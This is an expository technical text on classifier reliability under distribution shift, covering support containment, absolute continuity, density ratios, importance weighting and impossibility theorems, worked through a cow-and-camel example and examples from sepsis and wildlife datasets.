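# Support Overlap and Classifier Reliability under Distribution Shift

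## Distributions, support and kinds of shift

In machine learning, distribution shift is a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it is later used on. The models considered here are classifiers, functions that take an input, such as a photograph or a patient's record, and return one label from a fixed list. Some shifts do no harm, while others cause a classifier that made almost no mistakes in training to be wrong most of the time. Much depends on whether the training data included at least some examples of every kind of input that appears later.

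Anyone who trains a system in one place and uses it in another faces this problem. Fergus (2026), in *Standing on Open Shoulders*, calls it a persistent difficulty for software that identifies animals in camera-trap photographs, and cites an earlier model that identified 95.6% of animals correctly where it had been trained but only 68.7% at new places. Tranchellini, Farag and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating deep learning sepsis prediction models in ICUs under distribution shift*, trained a network on Swiss intensive-care patients to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It scored 0.665 on American patients, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The same kind of network trained on American data scored 0.750.

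### Error, loss and the choice of a classifier

Training examples are modeled as draws from a probability distribution P, the training distribution, and the inputs a classifier meets in use as draws from Q, the test distribution. Each draw consists of an input x and its true label y. *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Aaronson, Lee and Li, 2026) defines the error rate of a classifier h under a distribution as Pr[h(x) ≠ y], the probability that h mislabels a random draw. The same h therefore has one error rate under P and another under Q, and a low error rate under P is useful only if the error rate under Q is also low. A developer can't observe either rate directly, but can measure the training error, which is the share of the training examples that h mislabels.

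A loss function generalises this count by scoring a single prediction against the true label. A classifier's risk is its average loss under a distribution. If the loss is 1 for a mistake and 0 for a correct answer, the risk equals the error rate. Neural networks usually train on a smoother loss such as cross-entropy, which rises as the network gives the right label a lower probability. Small changes to the network then make small changes to the loss, so an algorithm can reduce the loss in small steps.

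The standard learning method is empirical risk minimization (ERM), which chooses the available classifier with the lowest average loss on the training examples. The available classifiers make up the hypothesis class, which might be all straight-line boundaries between two groups of points, or everything a given neural network can compute as its weights vary. A problem is realizable when some member of the class makes no errors, under P or under Q. Aaronson and colleagues guarantee realizability in their basic theorems by assuming that the true labelling rule belongs to the class.

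Most learning theory assumes that P and Q are the same. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, note that ERM can do well under that assumption and may fail severely without it. For realizable problems, theorems from the 1980s give a number of training examples that is enough for every classifier in the class that fits them all to have, very probably, a low error rate on fresh draws from P. These theorems don't cover inputs that P never produces. Aaronson and colleagues illustrate the gap with a network that has learned to tell cats from dogs on photographs whose top-left pixel is always red. The training data can't rule out that the network swaps its two answers whenever that pixel is yellow, because the sensible rule and the swapping rule agree on every training photograph. Nobody expects a real network to behave like this, but those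 theorems don't explain why. Some restriction on how Q may differ from P is unavoidable because, as Yu and colleagues point out, no model can generalise to a test distribution that bears no resemblance to its training distribution.

### Cows and camels, on grass and on sand

In *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (2018), Beery, Van Horn and Perona described classifiers that recognise cows in ordinary surroundings but miss or mislabel them on beaches. They also measured a related effect on photographs from twenty camera traps. The error rate was about 19% at the training locations and 41% at new locations in the same region with the same species.

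*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) presents a thought experiment about classifying cows and camels. Most pictures of cows come from green pastures and most pictures of camels from deserts, so a network can do well in training by labelling green landscapes "cow" and beige ones "camel". It then fails on an easy picture of a cow on sand. Arjovsky and colleagues call a correlation spurious when nobody expects it to hold in the future as it held in the past. The background is therefore a spurious feature, while the animal's shape is the relevant feature, the one on which the label depends. They also assume that training data come from several environments, such as different places, times or measuring conditions, each with its own distribution. For example, cows might stand on green in 80% of the cow pictures from one country and 90% of those from another. This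 variation suggests that the background does not determine whether the animal is a cow.

The example is easy to calculate with if each picture has just two features, a shape (cow or camel) and a background (grass or sand), and the correct label is always the shape. *Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery* (Aubin, Słowik and colleagues, 2021) contains an earlier, closely similar example that uses numerical features instead of pictures. Animal and background are mismatched (a cow on sand or a camel on grass) 5%, 3% and 1% of the time in its three training environments, and are paired at random in its test data. A harsher test reverses the usual pairing, so that nine in ten test pictures are mismatched. The training distribution for this test can be either covered, with one in ten pictures mismatched, or uncovered, with none mismatched.

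| Picture | Correct label | Label by background | Training, covered | Training, uncovered | Test, both versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass | cow | cow | 45% | 50% | 5% |
| Camel on sand | camel | camel | 45% | 50% | 5% |
| Cow on sand | cow | camel | 5% | 0 | 45% |
| Camel on grass | camel | cow | 5% | 0 | 45% |

The rule "go by the background" errs only on the two mismatched kinds of picture. Its training error rate is 5% + 5% = 10% in the covered version and 0 in the uncovered version. Its test error rate is 45% + 45% = 90% in both versions, whereas the rule "go by the shape" never errs.

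With four kinds of picture and two labels, there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 possible classifiers. Suppose the hypothesis class contains all of them. In the covered version, only the classifier that uses shape has zero training error, and ERM will find it given enough examples. In the uncovered version, the training data determine the labels of only two kinds of picture, so four classifiers fit perfectly. One uses shape, one uses background, one answers "camel" only for a camel on sand, and one answers "cow" only for a cow on grass. Their test error rates are 0, 90%, 45% and 45%, but they all have the same training loss, so ERM could return any of them. The covered version can also fail if the hypothesis class is too limited. If the class contained only rules based on background, the problem would no longer be realizable, and ERM would choose a rule that errs on 10% of training pictures and 90%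 of test pictures.

According to *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026), many methods against spurious backgrounds implicitly assume that some training samples break the link between background and label. The covered version includes such samples, but the zeros in the uncovered column mean that the uncovered version has none, so it doesn't meet this assumption.

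Monitoring each feature separately would not reveal the change between training and test, because half the pictures show cows and half show grass in all three distributions. The only change is in how often cows and grass appear together. In the uncovered version, a cow on sand is an unseen combination, because training included pictures of cows and pictures of sand, but none of cows on sand.

### Covariate shift and concept shift

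A distribution over labelled inputs has two parts: how often each input occurs and how the label depends on the input. *Covariate Shift in High-Dimensional Random Feature Regression* (2021) defines covariate shift as a change in the distribution of the inputs while the distribution of labels given the inputs stays fixed. In concept shift, the distribution of labels given the inputs changes, so the same input can have different correct labels in different environments. A hospital's data undergo covariate shift when it starts admitting older patients, and concept shift when it adopts a new criterion for diagnosing sepsis, because identical records may then receive different labels.

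The cow and camel example is a case of covariate shift, because the animal's shape determines the label both in training and at test time. But the kind of shift depends on what counts as the input. A learner that sees only the background faces concept shift, because the relation between its input and the label reverses. In the covered version, 90% of the grassy pictures show cows in training (45 out of 50), but only 10% do at test time (5 out of 50). A feature is spurious if its relation to the label can change in this way while the relation between the full picture and the label stays the same.

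In practice, a change of location tends to mix the two kinds of shift. Tranchellini and colleagues list differences between hospitals in labelling practices, vital signs and patient demographics. Santamaria, Isaza and Giraldo (2026) report in *WildIng* that the accuracy of a wildlife classifier trained on African photographs fell from 84.77% on African photographs to 16.17% on American ones. This drop is far larger than those between neighbouring cameras, but the two continents also have different animals, so we cannot attribute all of it to unfamiliar scenery.

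### Support, and how two supports can stand to each other

The support of a distribution is, roughly, the set of inputs that it can produce. When there are finitely many possible inputs, as with the four kinds of picture, the support is the set of inputs with probability above zero. This definition fails for continuous inputs, because any single point usually has probability zero. In *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts*, Chen and Xia (2025) use the general definition, under which a point belongs to the support if every open region around it has positive probability.

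Support is a property of the distribution, not the sample. In the covered version, a sample of 20 training pictures has about a 12% chance (0.9 to the power 20) of including no mismatch. A learner with such a sample is no better off than in the uncovered version, but more training pictures will help only in the covered version.

Fang, Lu and colleagues (2023) distinguish four relations between training support and test support in *Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems*. They define support over input-label pairs, but comparing the inputs is enough if the same rule always determines each input's label. All four relations can arise in the cows and camels example if we also allow test sets that contain only pictures taken on sand.

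| Relation of the supports | Training pictures | Test pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | covered version, all four kinds | all four kinds |
| Training wider | covered version, all four kinds | cows and camels on sand |
| Test wider | uncovered version, cow on grass and camel on sand | all four kinds |
| Partly overlapping | uncovered version, cow on grass and camel on sand | cows and camels on sand |

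In the last row, both supports include the camel on sand, but the cow on grass occurs only in training and the cow on sand only at test time. The supports could also have nothing in common, a case Fang and colleagues leave out. They think the last two relations are now the more common ones because of biases in how people collect data. For instance, a training set may include only some of a class's subclasses.

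In the first two rows, the test support lies inside the training support, a condition called support containment. Many papers call it "support overlap", which can be confusing because supports that only partly overlap do not satisfy it, and because Chen and Xia use the phrase for the stricter condition that the supports are equal. For continuous inputs, the exact condition applies to events rather than single points. Every event with positive probability under Q must also have positive probability under P.

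Containment either holds or fails, while the density ratio measures how much more or less common an input is under Q than under P. It is the input's probability, or probability density, under Q divided by that under P. In the covered version, the ratio is 5/45, or one ninth, for a cow on grass and 45/5, or nine, for a cow on sand, so cows on sand are nine times as common at test time as in training. Importance weighting, a standard correction for shift, weights each training example by this ratio. In the uncovered version, the ratio for a cow on sand would be 45/0, which is undefined, and the training data contain no such picture to weight.

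Missing support also makes it harder to distinguish covariate shift from concept shift. Chen and Xia show that measures of concept shift, which compare the labels an input receives under P and under Q, become ill-defined on inputs that only one of the distributions produces. If the training distribution contains no cows on sand, it does not determine how often a cow on sand is labelled "cow". The uncovered version still counts as covariate shift, but only because the example stipulates that the label is the shape everywhere, which no amount of data from P could confirm.

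Fang and colleagues illustrate the consequence with a small experiment. Points lie in four squares arranged two by two, and the training distribution covers only the two squares on the left, with red points at the top and blue points at the bottom. The test distribution covers all four. In one variant the squares on the right continue the pattern, and in the other they reverse it. The learner had 200 training points and one labelled point from each of the four squares. The importance-weighting method used those four points only to set its weights. It did very well in the first variant and very badly in the second, where their analysis puts the accuracy of a classifier that simply extends the left-hand boundary to the right at 50%, no better than guessing. Because the training distribution is identical in the two variants, the method succeeded in the first only because the right-hand squares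 happened to match the simplest extension of the rule.

The rule "go by the background" was right on 90% of the covered training pictures but wrong on 90% of the test pictures. If the training support contains the test support, how much does that guarantee about the test performance of a classifier that did well in training? And if some test inputs lie outside the training support, what other knowledge, about which features matter or what form the labelling rule takes, can replace containment?

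## What support containment guarantees and what it leaves open

Suppose the labelling rule is the same in training and at test time, the test support lies inside the training support, and a classifier gives the correct label everywhere on the training support. Every test input then lies where the classifier is correct, so the classifier makes no errors at test time, however much the proportions change. In the covered version of the cow and camel example, mismatched pictures go from one in ten to nine in ten, and the rule "go by the shape" is still always right.

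The argument is valid, but a developer rarely knows that all its premises hold, and slightly weakening one of them can make the conclusion fail.

### Equal supports are not quite enough

A classifier with low training error can still be wrong on parts of the training support. Even if its error rate under P is exactly zero, it can mislabel inputs whose total probability is zero. With continuous inputs, these can include points in the support, but with finitely many possible inputs they can't, because every input in the support then has positive probability.

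Take the numbers from 0 to 1 as inputs. The rational numbers among them, which are the fractions of whole numbers, form an endless list. Let P give probability 1/2 to the first number on the list, 1/4 to the second, 1/8 to the third, and so on. Every interval, however short, contains rational numbers, so the support of P is the whole range from 0 to 1. Let Q be the uniform distribution, which has the same support. Now take a classifier that is right at every rational number and wrong at every irrational one. Its error rate is 0 under P and 1 under Q, because the rational numbers take up no length at all. (To see this, cover the first number on the list with an interval of length 0.005, the second with one half as long, and so on. Together the intervals are at most 0.01 long, and we could have started with any smaller length.)

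The exact condition is absolute continuity, which requires every event with probability zero under the training distribution P to have probability zero under the test distribution Q. A classifier that mislabels inputs with probability zero in training therefore also does so with probability zero at test time. The condition is also necessary for this guarantee to hold for every classifier. If some event A has probability zero under P but not under Q, a classifier that follows the labelling rule outside A and contradicts it on A has no training error, but its test error equals the probability of A under Q. Chen and Xia mention assumptions that serve the same purpose in other fields, such as "positivity" in causal inference.

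Containment can also hold without absolute continuity in less artificial cases. *Phase Transition in Nonparametric Minimax Rates for Covariate Shifts on Approximate Manifolds* (2025) notes that density ratios do not exist when training and test inputs have different intrinsic dimensions. For example, if training inputs fill a square evenly and test inputs all lie on its diagonal, the training support contains the test support, but the diagonal has zero area and so zero probability in training.

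Still, no practical method would return a classifier that is wrong at exactly the irrational numbers. Suppose the true rule and every classifier in the hypothesis class are thresholds, which give one label below a cut-off and the other at or above it. Two different thresholds disagree on a whole interval, which must contain rational numbers, so a threshold with zero error under P is right everywhere. The condition therefore only has to hold for events on which some classifier in the class could differ from the true rule.

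*Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift* (2026) applies the one-step proof to representations, the condensed descriptions of inputs that a model uses to predict labels. If a representation keeps all the information about the label in the training inputs, absolute continuity ensures that it also does so for the test inputs. In the covered version, a representation that records only the animal's shape keeps all this information both in training and at test time. In the uncovered version, a representation that records only the background also keeps it all in training, because the background determines the label of every training picture. But absolute continuity fails in this version, and the representation no longer keeps all the information about the label at test time.

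### As good as possible, or as good as in training

So far each input has had one correct label. Often, though, the input leaves the label uncertain, as when a blurred photograph taken at night could show either animal. In such cases no classifier can always be right, and the best one gives the more likely label for each input.

Suppose this best classifier is wrong about 1% of daytime pictures and 30% of night pictures, and nine in ten training pictures were taken during the day. Its training error rate is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 30% = 3.9%. If nine in ten test pictures were taken at night, its test error rate is 0.1 × 1% + 0.9 × 30% = 27.1%. The error rate rises about sevenfold even though the supports are equal, the relation between picture and label has not changed, and no classifier could do better.

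The same classifier is best in both environments because the more likely label at an input does not depend on how common that input is. *Lecture 3* (Tian, 2024) derives the corresponding result for models that output probabilities, when the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the true label. The true label probabilities have the lowest expected loss at each input, so they also have the lowest average loss under any distribution of inputs.

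Under absolute continuity, then, an optimal classifier stays optimal, but its error rate may change. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023) accordingly measure success by excess risk, the difference between a model's test risk and the lowest test risk that any model in the class could achieve. So a fall in accuracy after deployment doesn't by itself show that the classifier learned the wrong rule. A comparison with a model trained in the new environment is more informative. The sepsis network trained on Swiss patients did worse on American patients than the same kind of network trained on American data, and the difficulty of the American cases cannot explain that gap.

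### When no available classifier is right everywhere

A hypothesis class is misspecified if it does not contain the true relation between inputs and labels. With a fixed labelling rule, every classifier in the class then mislabels some inputs, and which mistakes add least to the overall error rate depends on which inputs are common.

Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, give an example with inputs from 0 to 1 and threshold classifiers that predict 1 below a cut-off and 0 above it. The correct label is 1 except on a stretch near the right-hand end, where it is 0. Let that stretch run from 0.85 to 0.95. If the training inputs are uniform, the cut-off with the lowest training error is 0.85, which is wrong only on the last 5% of inputs. Suppose all the test inputs lie between 0.95 and 1. The training support contains them, but the classifier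 is wrong about every one. A cut-off at 1 would make no test errors, but its training error is 10%, so ERM does not select it. More training data doesn't help, because it only brings the cut-off ERM selects closer to 0.85.

Importance weighting helps here. The density ratio is 20 above 0.95 and zero below it, so the weighted training sample consists only of inputs labelled 1, and the learner moves the cut-off to the right. Shimodaira's *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (2000) proved more generally that for parametric models (those with a fixed form and a limited number of parameters), the density ratio is the best weight when the model is misspecified and the sample is very large. If the model is correct, it is best not to weight at all.

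Shimodaira's analysis left open what happens with limited data, and whether some method other than a weighted fit could do better. Ge and colleagues answered both questions for a broad set of correctly specified parametric models. They showed that ordinary maximum likelihood, which chooses the parameters that make the observed labels most probable, is as good as any method up to a constant factor. Its excess risk falls in proportion to 1/n for n training examples, with a larger constant if the test loss depends heavily on parameters that are hard to estimate from the training inputs. The result does not require a bounded density ratio, because the form of the model lets the learner infer the labels of inputs that were rare in training.

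Ge and colleagues argue that correct specification is increasingly realistic because large models can express almost any relation. I think this is only half of what the theorem needs, because it also assumes that the training loss has a single minimum. The class of all sixteen cow and camel classifiers contains the true rule, but in the uncovered version four of them tie for the lowest training loss.

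Weighting can also make the fit unstable, because a few examples with very large ratios can dominate it. Zhang, Xie and Zhang (2026), in *Handling covariate shift by model averaging*, raise each ratio to a power between 0 (no weighting) and 1 (full weighting), then average the models fitted with different powers. If the model is correct, every power leads to the same coefficients in the long run. If it is misspecified, powers below 1 may lead away from the best coefficients for the test distribution, but they make the fit more stable.

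To compute the weights, a learner needs at least unlabelled test inputs. *Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, 2012) describes a case in which a learner cannot do without them. Training inputs are spread evenly over a cube, and the hypothesis class contains only flat boundaries through a fixed point, many of which perform equally badly on the training distribution. The best boundary for the test distribution depends on which half of a smaller region holds more of the test inputs, which a learner cannot determine from labelled training data.

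### When the labelling rule changes

Containment is a condition on inputs, so it gives no protection against concept shift. If a hospital changes its criterion for sepsis but not its intake of patients, a classifier that was always right becomes wrong about every patient whose diagnosis has changed. Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues (2021) describe the extreme case for two labels in *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*. If new environments may differ without restriction, one of them could assign the opposite of every label the classifier gives, so no method can guarantee an error rate below 100%.

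Ben-David and colleagues change the threshold example so that the correct label of every test input is 0. This makes the cut-off at 0.85 always right instead of always wrong, and the importance-weighted learner wrong instead of right. The labelled training data and the unlabelled test inputs are the same in both cases, so the learner has no data that could show whether weighting will help or do great damage.

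The assumption of covariate shift excludes the second case, but data seldom confirm it. Ben-David and colleagues point out that when there are far more possible inputs than samples, the same input is unlikely to appear in both the source and target samples. Almost any pattern of labels is then consistent with a fixed labeling rule, so the assumption that the rule is fixed has to be justified by knowledge of the subject, such as the fact that a cow on sand is still a cow.

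### Two rules that agree on all the training data

Now suppose the labelling rule is fixed but absolute continuity fails, so that some event A has probability zero in training and positive probability a at test time. Take any labelling rule with two labels, and construct another that agrees with it outside A and gives the opposite label on A. Both rules produce the same training data. For each input in A, a classifier's answer is wrong under exactly one of the two rules. Its test error rates under the two rules therefore add up to at least a, so at least one of these rates is a/2 or more.

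In the uncovered version, A is the event that the picture is mismatched, and a is 90%. The two rules are "go by the shape" and "go by the background." A learner that always goes by the shape has an error rate of 0 if the shape rule is true and 90% if the background rule is true. One that answers "camel" only for a camel on sand has a 45% error rate under either rule. No learner can guarantee an error rate below 45%. People know that the label "cow" refers to the animal, but the training pictures don't contain this information.

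Aaronson and colleagues trace the problem to a puzzle that the philosopher Nelson Goodman posed in 1946. Something is "grue" if it is green until a certain future date and blue afterwards. The emeralds seen so far support "emeralds are grue" and "emeralds are green" equally. Goodman argued that simplicity does not settle the choice, because people who had grown up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" (blue until that date and green afterwards) would find "green" the more complicated notion. Aaronson and colleagues conclude that success can depend on which hypotheses a learning algorithm favours by default, even when the data, the two distributions and the hypothesis class are fixed.

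Having unlabelled test inputs does not remove the difficulty. Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath (2019), in *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations*, divide a square into quarters. Training inputs come from the upper left and lower right, test inputs come from the lower left and upper right, and the label depends only on whether a point is in the upper or lower half. A rule based on horizontal position can also fit the training data perfectly, but it is wrong about every test point. Many methods for handling shift look for a representation that has the same distribution in training and at test time. Here both vertical and horizontal position meet that condition, so it provides no basis for choosing the correct one.

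### The impossibility theorems

Ben-David and colleagues turned this kind of argument into theorems about three assumptions that researchers had often relied on:

- covariate shift, meaning that the labelling rule is fixed;
- similar inputs, meaning that P and Q give nearly the same probability to every event on which two classifiers in the class disagree;
- a good joint classifier, meaning that some classifier in the class has a low error rate under both P and Q.

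Earlier work had shown that similar inputs and a good joint classifier are enough together. The test error of any classifier in the class is at most its training error, plus the largest difference in probability between P and Q over those events, plus the lowest sum of training and test error that any one classifier in the class achieves. Ben-David and colleagues proved that covariate shift cannot replace either of these two assumptions. In both cases, for any number of labelled training examples and unlabelled test inputs, they construct distributions for which every learner fails under some labelling rule. Failure here means that, with probability at least one half, the learner's test error is at least one half.

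To show that covariate shift and similar inputs are not enough, they place evenly spaced points on a line. The odd-numbered points form the training distribution and are all labeled 0. The even-numbered points form the test distribution and are either all labeled 0 or all labeled 1. Any interval contains nearly the same share of odd points as of even points, so the two distributions are almost indistinguishable by a class of thresholds. But their supports do not overlap, and the training labels are compatible with both labelings of the test points. For each pair of samples the learner might receive, its error rates under the two possible rules add up to 1, so at least one of them is one half or more. Under one of the rules, the learner must therefore have an error rate of at least one half with probability at least one half over the samples.

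In the other proof, the test inputs all lie in a small stretch of the line that contains little of the training distribution, and training and test points again alternate within it. Whichever label the test points have, some threshold does well in both environments, but the learner can't identify it. The uncovered version of the cow and camel example has the same structure, because the shape rule is a perfect joint classifier but the training data don't identify it.

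These proofs use supports that don't overlap, but Ben-David and colleagues remark that their simpler examples behave the same way if every missing point has a very small training probability. Containment then holds, yet a training sample of any given size will probably contain none of those points.

### Assumptions that escape the theorems

Requiring both similar inputs and a good joint classifier avoids the impossibility results, but this can be far stricter than necessary. In the covered version, mismatched pictures have probability 10% under P and 90% under Q. The bound therefore allows the shape rule a test error of up to 80%, although containment implies that its error is zero. In the uncovered version, the bound is 90%, and the background rule's test error reaches it.

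Absolute continuity offers another solution if the learner knows a suitably limited class containing a classifier that is perfect on the training distribution. Ben-David notes that it matters which distribution the classifier is perfect on. In *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David and Urner studied learners that know only a class containing a perfect classifier for the test distribution. For these learners, the number of examples needed in the worst case grows without limit as the number of possible inputs grows, even if every input is at least half as probable in training as at test time. For 100-pixel black-and-white images, with a 10% error rate and a 10% chance of failure allowed, the lower bound Ben-David reports is almost 900 trillion examples, labelled and unlabelled combined.

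A learner can also assume that nearby inputs usually have the same label. Ben-David describes guarantees for giving each test input the label of its nearest training example, provided that training inputs are not too sparse where test inputs are common. In the example of odd and even points, the nearness assumption favours the label 0 for the even points. *Harnessing the Power of Vicinity-Informed Analysis for Classification under Covariate Shift* (2024) pursues guarantees for cases without containment, on the grounds that transfer often works there in practice. For cows and camels, though, nearness alone does not determine the label. A cow on sand differs in one feature from both a cow on grass and a camel on sand, so the learner must already know that shape matters more than background.

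Restrictions on the form of the rule can serve the same purpose if they are true and strong enough. Aaronson and colleagues favour rules that depend on few features, which excludes "grue" because it depends on the date as well as the kind of stone. In the uncovered version, the same preference excludes the two classifiers that combine shape with background. It leaves both the shape classifier and the background classifier, since each uses a single feature.

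The impossibility theorems also assume that the learner has no labelled test examples. In the uncovered version, two would be enough to identify the shape rule. A cow on sand labelled "cow" rules out the background rule and the classifier that answers "cow" only for a cow on grass. A camel on grass labelled "camel" then rules out the classifier that answers "camel" only for a camel on sand.

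## How much overlap is needed

Support containment protects a classifier that makes no mistakes on the training distribution. Real classifiers make some, and a shift can make the inputs they mislabel far more common. How much the error rate can rise depends on the density ratio.

### From training error to test error

Write r(x) for the density ratio of an input x, and B for the largest value of r. A classifier's test error rate is the total probability under Q of the inputs it mislabels. Since Q(x) = r(x)P(x) and r(x) is never more than B,

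test error rate = Σ Q(x) = Σ r(x)P(x) ≤ B × Σ P(x) = B × training error rate,

where each sum runs over the mislabelled inputs. For continuous inputs, integrals replace the sums. Kalavasis, Zadik and Zampetakis (2024), in *Transfer Learning Beyond Bounded Density Ratios*, start from the same inequality for the squared errors of numerical predictions.

In the covered version of the cow and camel example, B is 9. The rule "go by the background" has a training error rate of 10%, so the bound on its test error rate is 90%. The rule reaches this bound because all its mistakes are on mismatched pictures, where the ratio is highest. No smaller factor would therefore be correct for every classifier. A classifier that was wrong only about cows on grass would improve, from an error rate of 45% in training to 5% at test time. If the training error rate is one ninth or more, the bound is useless because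 it is at least 100%. To guarantee a test error rate of at most 1%, a developer would need a training error rate of about 0.11%.

A single extreme input can make B very large, even if that input hardly ever occurs. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives a bound that depends on an average instead. Let M be the second moment of the density ratio, the average of r(x)² under P. Then the test error rate is at most the square root of the product of M and the training error rate. In the covered version, M is 0.9 × (1/9)² + 0.1 × 9², or about 8.11, so the bound for the background rule is √(8.11 × 0.1), or just over 90%.

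M can be finite when B is infinite. For example, if the training and test distributions are normal with the same spread but different means, the ratio of test density to training density grows without limit in one tail, so B is infinite. M is still finite, although it grows exponentially with the square of the distance between the means. If the training distribution has the wider spread, B is finite too.

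### The weight ratio and the size of the sample

Both bounds start from a known training error rate. When a learner fits all its training examples, this rate is probably low but not known exactly, and making it lower takes more examples. Aaronson and colleagues calculate how many, using the weight ratio, which Ben-David, Shalev-Shwartz and Urner defined in 2012. For a chosen error level ε, the weight ratio ρ(ε) is the smallest ratio (strictly, the greatest lower bound) of training probability to test probability among all events with a test probability of at least ε. It lies between 0 and 1. In the covered version it is 1/9 for every ε up to 90%, because the mismatched pictures make up 10% of training and 90% of the test.

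The theorem applies when the true labelling rule belongs to the hypothesis class. It also uses the class's VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. For the sixteen cow and camel classifiers this is four. Take a sample of at least

C × (VC dimension) / (ε ρ(ε)) × log(1 / (δ ε ρ(ε)))

training examples, where C is a constant. With probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier in the class that fits the whole sample has a test error rate of at most ε.

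The proof adds one step to the classical theorem for a single distribution. If a classifier has a test error rate of at least ε, the inputs it mislabels have test probability at least ε, so by the definition of the weight ratio they have training probability at least ε ρ(ε). The classical theorem gives a sample size at which, with high probability, every classifier with an error rate that high on the training distribution mislabels at least one sampled example. Substituting ε ρ(ε) for ε in that theorem gives the result.

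Apart from the logarithm, the required sample grows in proportion to 1/ρ(ε), which is a factor of nine in the covered version. A direct calculation gives a similar factor. ERM over the sixteen classifiers is sure to avoid a 45% test error rate only if its sample includes both mismatched kinds of picture. A 95% chance of including both requires 72 pictures from the training distribution, compared with 7 from the test distribution.

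The weight ratio is never less than 1/B and can be much larger, because it excludes events too rare to matter. Suppose 1% of test pictures show animals in snow, which never appears in training, and the density ratio is at most nine for all other pictures. Containment fails and B is infinite. But any event with a test probability of 5% or more has at least four fifths of that probability outside the snow pictures, so ρ(5%) is at least 4/5 × 1/9, or about 0.089. The sample must be about 11 times as large as without a shift, instead of nine times. The theorem therefore still gives a guarantee when a small amount of support is missing, as long as the tolerated error rate exceeds the test probability of the missing part. In the uncovered version, the missing pictures make up 90% of the test, so the weight ratio is zero and the theorem gives no guarantee for any ε up to 90%.

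Aaronson and colleagues consider a weight ratio of zero usual in practice, so they turn to theorems that require overlap on only a few features. Even a large weight ratio is not enough without the assumption about the class. In Ben-David and Urner's hardness result, for instance, the weight ratio was at least one half.

### The price of importance weighting

The theorem covers learners that fit every training example. If no available classifier fits them all, the learner can use importance weighting, which multiplies the loss on each example by r(x), averages the results, and picks the classifier with the lowest average. The expected weighted loss is Σ P(x) r(x) × loss, which equals Σ Q(x) × loss, the test risk. Weighting changes the choice only if the candidates make errors on the training sample, since a loss of zero stays zero under any weight.

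A sample of 100 pictures from the covered version contains about 10 mismatched pictures, each with weight 9, and 90 matched ones, each with weight 1/9. The background rule mislabels the mismatched pictures, so its weighted error is 10 × 9 / 100, or 90%, and the learner correctly rejects it. But the number of mismatched pictures varies between samples with a standard deviation of three, and each one adds nine percentage points to the estimated error, so the estimate has a standard deviation of 27 points. With 12 mismatched pictures, the estimate is 108%, which is impossible for an error rate. Dividing by the total of the weights instead of by 100 prevents this but introduces a small bias.

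Cortes, Mansour and Mohri (2010) showed in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting* that the second moment M largely determines this instability. The weights average 1 under P, so their variance is M − 1, about 7.11 in the covered version. For n examples and bounded weights, the gap between weighted error and test risk is at most of the order of √(M/n), plus a term of the order of B/n. The B/n term shrinks faster, so the largest weight matters less as the sample grows. They also proved that if a class includes a classifier that is wrong about every input, then with some small fixed probability at least one classifier's weighted error is off by at least √((M − 1)/(4n)), which is 13 percentage points for 100 pictures.

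Effective sample size expresses the same loss as a number of examples. A learner could discard examples instead of weighting them, keeping each one with probability r(x)/B. The kept examples would be exact draws from the test distribution, but only one in B would be kept. From 100 covered pictures, the learner would keep all ten mismatched ones and about one of the others, 11 in total. Weighting does slightly better, with an effective sample size of about 12. The usual formula for effective sample size is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares, which is close to n/M for large samples. If a quantity varies independently of the weights, its weighted average over the 100 training pictures is about as precise as a plain average over 12 test pictures.

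When M is infinite, more data may hardly help. Cortes and colleagues describe training inputs with a standard deviation of 1 and test inputs with a standard deviation of 10, both normally distributed around zero. Most test inputs lie far from the center, where training inputs are extremely rare. The few training points there receive such large weights that they determine which classifier the learner chooses. For normal distributions, M is finite only if the ratio of the training standard deviation to the test standard deviation is more than about 0.71. In an experiment by Cortes and colleagues on mixtures of normal distributions in the plane, the learner soon succeeded at a ratio of 0.75, but at 0.3 its test error was still close to 50% after 5,000 training examples.

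A common remedy is to cap the weights. In *Nonparametric Goodness-of-fit Testing under Covariate Shift*, Hou and Xia (2026) simulated a regression problem with training inputs concentrated around −1 and test inputs around 1. Over 200 repetitions, capping made the weighted method's errors much more stable. Capping also introduces bias toward the training distribution. If we cap the weights in the covered version at 3 and divide by their total, the effective size of the 100 pictures rises from 12 to 18, but the estimated error of the background rule falls from 90% to 75%. Cortes and colleagues warn that capping doesn't always improve performance.

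### Many small differences add up

A density ratio of nine is modest, and inputs with many features can have far larger ratios even if no single feature's distribution changes much. Suppose an input consists of d independent binary features, each equal to 1 with probability 0.5 in training and 0.6 at test time. Every string of zeros and ones is possible in both environments, so the supports are identical.

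Each feature has a density ratio of 0.6/0.5 = 1.2 when the feature equals 1 and 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 when it equals 0. The second moment of this ratio is 0.5 × 1.2² + 0.5 × 0.8² = 1.04. Because the features are independent, both the ratios and their second moments multiply across the d features, so the whole input has second moment M = 1.04^d and maximum ratio B = 1.2^d.

| Number of features | Largest ratio B | Second moment M | Effective size of a million examples |
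|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.2 | 1.5 | about 676,000 |
| 100 | about 80 million | about 50 | about 20,000 |
| 1,000 | about 10^79 | about 10^17 | far below one |

An effective sample size can't be less than one, so the formula n/M doesn't describe a real sample when it gives a value below one. In such cases, one or a few examples carry almost all the weight. With 1,000 features, about half of all test inputs contain 600 or more ones, but a training input has about a one in seven billion chance of containing that many. A million training examples will almost certainly include no such input, even though the training distribution could produce every test input.

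This does not necessarily harm a classifier. If the label depends on a single feature and the classifier uses only that feature, the relevant density ratio is at most 1.2. It does cause problems for methods that weight or compare whole inputs, and for guarantees that must hold for every possible rule.

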